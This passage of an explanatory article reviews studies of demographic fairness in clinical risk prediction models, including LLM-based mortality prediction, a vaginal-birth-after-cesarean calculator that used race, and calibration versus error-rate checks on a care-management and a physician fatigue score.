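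Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, measured gaps by sex, age and race, but their model used laboratory results, vital signs and other structured data rather than notes. To reduce the gaps, they added to the prompt a similar past case that the model had got wrong, along with the correct outcome. The AUC rose from 80.6% to 87.3%, and the gaps shrank by more than 90% for sex and for some comparisons between Black and White patients. This fits the 2018 argument that extra information can improve accuracy and fairness together.

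*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used notes to predict type 2 diabetes. Systems based on large language models behaved inconsistently across demographic groups, while a smaller model built on the timing of events in the notes was generally fairer. The test sets had only 712 and 291 patients. The researchers matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race, so about half of each group had the disease. Matching removes the conflict that unequal event rates create, but the results do not show what the errors would be in a real clinic.

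Studies of structured data have reported small gaps. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) found racial differences of 1.1 points in AUC and 3.4 points in the false negative rate. Because the label is readmission, the false negative rate doesn't count patients who needed to return but never did.

Many developers do not check whether their models' errors differ by race or sex. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models and found none that evaluated fairness metrics. Chakradeo and colleagues note in their 2025 review that reporting guidelines now ask for such checks, but they describe their use in practice as limited.

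Their review also shows how a model can harm patients even when staff record its label reliably. A calculator introduced in 2007 predicted whether a woman with a previous cesarean could safely give birth vaginally. It used race as an input and gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance. Doctors who relied on it steered more of these women towards another cesarean. Its developers removed race in 2021.

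### The cost and fatigue scores

All of these standards use the label as the truth. The 2019 care-management score nearly passed a calibration check against cost, and counting its errors would not reveal the bias either, because a low score for a very sick Black patient with low bills would count as a correct prediction.

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates does not justify the racial gap in the fatigue score. Doctors' workloads did not differ by the patient's race, so a score could in principle both be calibrated for workload and have equal error rates.

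The earlier estimates can be used to calculate roughly how unequal the score's errors are. This calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves and that the cutoff is halfway between the average scores of light-week and heavy-week notes about White patients. The score would then wrongly flag about 43% of light-week notes about White patients, 48% of those about Black patients and 51% of those about Hispanic patients. It would miss about 43%, 38% and 35% of heavy-week notes about these groups, respectively.

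The extra flags are false alarms when measured against workload, but they would be correct if the doctors were less attentive to those patients, and counting errors against workload cannot show whether they were.
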